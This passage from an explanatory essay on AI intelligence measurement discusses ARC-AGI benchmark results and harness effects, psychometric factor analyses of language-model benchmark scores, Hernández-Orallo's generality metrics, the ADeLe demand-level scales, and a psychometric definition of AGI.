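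ARC Prize set a human standard by having about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a score of 100% means completing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. Because each baseline excludes people who failed the level, 100% is a higher standard than the average participant's performance.

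At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) put humans at 100% and the best AI models at 0.26%. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed near-perfect scores on all three versions:

| Version | Earlier AI score | Best AI score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (competition winner, 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.26% (March 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

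Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize uses two. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write for itself. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives the best result with each:

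| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the run | $26,098 | $18,817 |

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the provider adapter but 70.3% with the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness, so which model is ahead depends on the harness.

Testing people cost much less. ARC Prize paid its participants $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. Excluding these bonuses, the cheaper of the two runs in the table cost as much as about 1,470 human attempts.

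With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even when they could complete the games, but it observed that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

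### What a high ARC score means

The first two versions of ARC measure only one of the four quantities in Chollet's formula, skill. ARC-AGI-3 also roughly measures experience, because a player that needs fewer actions has learned from fewer observations. No version measures how much a system already knew. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that ARC did not quantify generalization difficulty either.

This matters for language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and code. Their training may also include published ARC puzzles and similar ones that developers have made. Chollet's formula counts all useful knowledge from this training as priors, because the model has it before it starts the task. Two models with the same ARC score could therefore differ greatly in intelligence as he defines it.

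ARC-AGI-3 could rank two systems in the opposite order from Chollet's formula. In the earlier example of two equally skilled systems, the formula gave System A the higher score because System B started with most of the solution. But System B needed less experience, so it would probably use fewer actions and score higher on ARC-AGI-3.

A comparison under the formula would be easier if developers had to start from similar knowledge. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It scored far below GPT-6.2, but it may also have started with far less knowledge. Without an estimate of the priors, we can't tell which model would rank higher under the formula.

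After OpenAI disputed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet explained in 2026 which test conditions he considers fair. ARC Prize had measured 7.78% for this model and 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI replied that its model would beat Opus 5 with the latest version of its programming interface and two additional settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are available to every customer, but not a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He admits that different settings make scores less comparable, but finds this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

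Zeng and colleagues' harness shows why he draws this line. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check that program against the game so far, and plan with it. On the public games, the harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model. In Chollet's terms, the harness's designers had supplied part of the solution.

He deals with computing by reporting its cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost beside score, on the principle that intelligence includes solving problems with few resources. Reporting the cost of a run does not control for training data, however. For that, ARC relies on secret games and on the assumption that core knowledge is enough to solve them. Keeping the games secret prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but the model may still have practiced extensively on similar games.

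ARC Prize regards GPT-6 Astra's result as real progress in generalization, but does not claim that the model has artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and that definition. A low score on games that people can complete is good evidence of such a gap, but an AI with a perfect score may still have one that this test doesn't detect.

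Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's warning about CAPTCHAs, which they made when writing about IQ tests, also fits the way ARC has developed. Its designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, and replace them when AI catches up. Unlike a CAPTCHA, which tests a narrow skill like reading distorted letters, every version of ARC tests the learning of unfamiliar rules. But the versions don't form a scale. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, and neither score indicates how difficult a problem it could solve in general. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

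## Statistics: measuring abilities across many language models

Language models already have scores on dozens of ordinary benchmarks, and some researchers use the statistical methods of psychometrics to look for the abilities behind those scores.

### Factor analysis

The scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Factor analysis is a way to estimate, from the correlations between the columns, a few unobserved variables, called factors, that would account for those correlations. In the simplest case, a test's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two. If a single factor accounts for all the correlations and two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, the tests should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains, here 81% and 64%. Studies usually report this share averaged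 over all tests.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied the method to 29 models, mostly variants of GPT-3 and its contemporaries, and 27 tasks. Hernández-Orallo was one of the co-authors. They found three factors, which together explained 82% of the variance:

- Comprehension includes answering questions about a passage and summarizing news articles.
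- Language modeling is the prediction of the next piece of a text.
- Reasoning includes mathematics and abstract patterns.

Larger models tended to do better on all three. Instruction-tuned models, which get extra training in following instructions, tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modeling. A single general ability would not easily explain this.

Twenty-nine models are very few for factor analysis, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and got nearly the same factors. But two OpenAI models scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, while the next best model scored 1.04 and 23 of the 29 scored below zero. Without those two models, the factor might have been quite different.

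Ilić and Gignac (2023) came to a different conclusion in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. The final version of their study uses scores from March 2024 for 591 models on 12 tests. They expected the tests to form four groups (reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialized knowledge), following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. A statistical model with these groups did not give a usable solution. The best description they found had one general factor, which explained 66% of the variance, and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading combined.

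The g factor typically explains only 40 to 50% of the variance in people's test scores. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the share is higher for language models partly because models can take very long tests without getting tired, which makes their scores more reliable. The tests in their study were also more alike than those in a full human test battery, and none covered spatial ability.

A newer analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also finds a single factor:

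| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three | 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general, one weaker | 66% by the general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One | 75% |

The 2026 study presents its result as evidence of both a general capability and a weakness in current benchmarks, since many appear to measure the same thing.

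Factors describe differences within a group of models, so they can change when the group does. If a group contains small and large models trained on similar data, the large ones will probably do better on every test, so all the tests will correlate and a general factor will appear. If the models are all the same size, but half specialize in programming and half in translation, scores on the two kinds of test may correlate negatively. The factors differ between these groups, even though a model that belongs to both has the same abilities in each. The three studies in the table used different tests as well as different models, so we can't tell which difference explains their disagreement.

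*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that factor models wrongly treat a language model's size as a capability. It presents an alternative that avoids this mistake and explains the scores more simply. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated with the number of parameters at 0.54, which corresponds to about 29% of the variance. Size therefore matters, but it is probably not all that the factor reflects.

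### Capability and generality

Hernández-Orallo had objected to this use of factors two years before he co-wrote the factor study, because the g factor describes a population, not how general any one member of it is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposed two measures that require only a single agent's results and the difficulty of each task.

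They plot the agent's success against difficulty. Let h be the difficulty and ψ(h) the share of tasks at that difficulty that the agent solves. Capability is the area under the curve:

Capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality depends on how sharply the curve falls. An agent is fully general if it solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure the departure from this ideal as the spread, and define generality as its reciprocal:

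Spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

Generality = 1 / spread

Take three agents and tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

| Agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

If the tasks are spread evenly across difficulties, all three agents solve half of them and so have the same average score. The first agent is also the most predictable, because we can predict whether it will solve a task from the task's difficulty alone.

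Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures to C-test results from 48 people and 12 computer programs, using Kt as the difficulty. Two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most people. They solved some difficult series that followed such progressions and failed simple ones that didn't. Measuring generality therefore partly addresses the weakness in the C-test that the 960-line Perl program exposed, because a narrow program can still score high, but its low generality may show that it is narrow. Among the people, the more capable also tended to be more general.

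The measures were less successful at separating people from Q-learning. In the data from the 2011 trial, Q-learning was more general than people. Generality here means consistent success across the tasks in one test, so a simple program can be very general on a test with a narrow range of tasks.

The results also depend on how we define difficulty. The same study compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers by the size of their petals and sepals. The most capable program was a neural network under one measure of difficulty, but a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, under another. Choosing a measure of difficulty raises a problem similar to choosing a reference machine for K.

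### ADeLe

Kt is a natural measure of difficulty for letter series, but there is no practical way to calculate it for a question about history or medicine. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to rate the difficulty of such questions. Hernández-Orallo is one of the senior authors, and the team includes a psychometrician from the Educational Testing Service, which produces the GRE. The team calls its collection of rated questions ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

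A demand level is a rating of how much of a given ability a question requires. ADeLe has 18 scales:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualization, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
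| Knowledge (5) | Applied, formal, natural and social sciences; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere); volume (how long it takes to read and complete) |

Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three sample questions for each. OpenAI's GPT-4o read the rubric and a question, reasoned step by step, and gave a rating. It rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings in total. Five people also rated a sample. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, their average agreement with one another was 0.83, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus was 0.86. All five co-wrote the paper, so this doesn't show that outsiders would understand the rubrics the same way.

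Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives the Sally-Anne problem from developmental psychology as an example. Sally puts her marble in a basket and goes away, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it? The question might get a 4 for understanding other minds, because the answer depends on Sally's false belief, and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. It should also get a low rating for atypicality, because the problem is famous and a model may have memorized the answer from its training data.

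#### What the levels mean

Zhou and colleagues began with the knowledge scales, where levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They estimated from education statistics that about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l, which means nearly everyone at level 1, one person in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. They used this as a rule of thumb for all the scales, so that a 4 in logical reasoning would be comparable to a 4 in natural science.

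The levels therefore refer only loosely to human populations, because nobody set them by testing the questions on people. The rule can be far off. The Sally-Anne problem is at level 4, so only one person in a thousand should get it right, but most schoolchildren can.

This is a considerable change from the C-test, whose difficulty came from computation alone. Chollet's objection that Hernández-Orallo rejects a human frame of reference doesn't apply well to ADeLe, because its abilities have to be ones that people can understand and its levels are based on how many people could answer a question. Zhou and colleagues keep the older aim of an absolute scale. They intend level 4 to be twice as demanding as level 2, although the rubrics only rank questions.

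#### Reading off a model's abilities

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues select the questions rated at least as high on that scale as on any other. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. This is close to the 2021 definition of capability as the area under the curve, because that area is about equal to the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

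Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that if they repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, its accuracy would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The ability score doesn't depend on other models either. Zhou and colleagues contrast it with the factors in both factor studies, which come from a population of models and need interpretation afterwards.

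A full profile has 18 such abilities and can explain why a model does well on one mathematics benchmark and badly on another. For example, a small DeepSeek reasoning model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school problems that typically demand level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning. It scored 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, where some demands reach 4 or 5.

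The ratings also show that benchmarks often measure something other than what their designers claim. The questions in a civil service exam that was supposed to test logical reasoning varied more in how much knowledge of the applied and social sciences they required. No benchmark in the collection measured its intended abilities well without also requiring others. This may be one reason factor analyses find such strong general factors, since tests that share unintended demands tend to correlate.

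Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the most capable. Larger models had more knowledge. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds, though this last result is based on only about 300 questions.

None of these models is current. The battery would need harder questions for today's best models, since even o1 answered 84% of it correctly. The highest rating is 5+, and the method assumes that success falls to zero by level 20, so any ability estimate above 5 depends partly on that assumption. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics that would divide 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+.

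#### Predicting success

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. For each model, they trained a simple statistical program on the 18 ratings and an estimate of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared it with a program that used numerical representations of the question's words, and with a Llama model they had trained to make predictions from the text.

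They scored the predictions by AUROC. Take one question that the model answered correctly and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word representations | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
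| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings predicted no better than Llama on familiar tasks, but they did better on new ones. This is good evidence that they measure real properties of the questions, even if their link to human populations is weak. The predictions were less reliable for the strongest reasoning models. On new benchmarks, AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for o1, partly because the battery had few questions that were hard for o1.

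"New" here means new to the predictor, not necessarily to the model, so the result does not show that the model can generalize in Chollet's sense.

None of the 18 scales measures learning efficiency. The closest is "conceptualization, learning and abstraction", which rates how much a question requires the test-taker to form new concepts or find a rule from examples. A model with high ability on this scale can solve hard problems of this kind, but it may have needed a lot of experience to learn how. Atypicality helps identify questions that a model may have memorized, but it doesn't measure how much the model knew beforehand.

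### Human abilities as a definition of AGI

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used psychometrics to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

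A single percentage is easy to understand, but it hides how a system's abilities differ. A system that matched an educated adult on nine abilities and lacked the tenth would score 90%, whether or not most jobs require the missing ability. The scale also stops at human level, so it can't show how far a system surpasses people. ADeLe avoids both problems by scoring each ability separately, on scales with no upper limit.

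Chollet had warned against using psychologists' lists of human abilities as a strict template for AI. He accepts a human frame of reference, but he is concerned that such a list, like an IQ test, may leave out something that people take for granted and a machine lacks.

*A Definition of AGI* calls the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition. But the evidence for the theory comes from correlations among people's test scores. When Ilić and Gignac tested language models for four of the groups it predicts, they did not find them. They used ordinary benchmarks that they had matched to the theory themselves, so better tests might still reveal the groups. The ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* are a reasonable checklist of what educated people can do, but until someone finds the groups in language models, we can't assume that a model's abilities naturally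 divide the same way.

Hernández-Orallo has published his own response, which his homepage lists as "New Definitions of AGI? This is our take". He co-wrote "Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics" in *Communications of the ACM*, so he isn't opposed to psychometrics in AI. ADeLe's list of abilities also draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but combines it with research on animals and AI. Zhou and colleagues write that reasoning and comprehension are meaningful for machines, whereas working memory and processing speed, two standard abilities in human testing, reveal little about AI systems. They also don't assume that abilities will correlate in machines as they do in people.

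Other critics think such definitions leave something out. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* argues that we all intuitively know that GPT-5 lacks something, although nobody has yet defined precisely what.

The psychologist Gignac has a more specific doubt about giving human tests to language models. He and his colleague Szodorai define artificial intelligence as the capacity to complete novel tasks, and they suggest that current language models may instead show "artificial achievement", meaning expertise acquired in training. This is why Ilić and Gignac call their general factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence". The same test can measure different things in different test-takers, because a reasoning problem that is new to a person may be routine for a model that has seen thousands like it.
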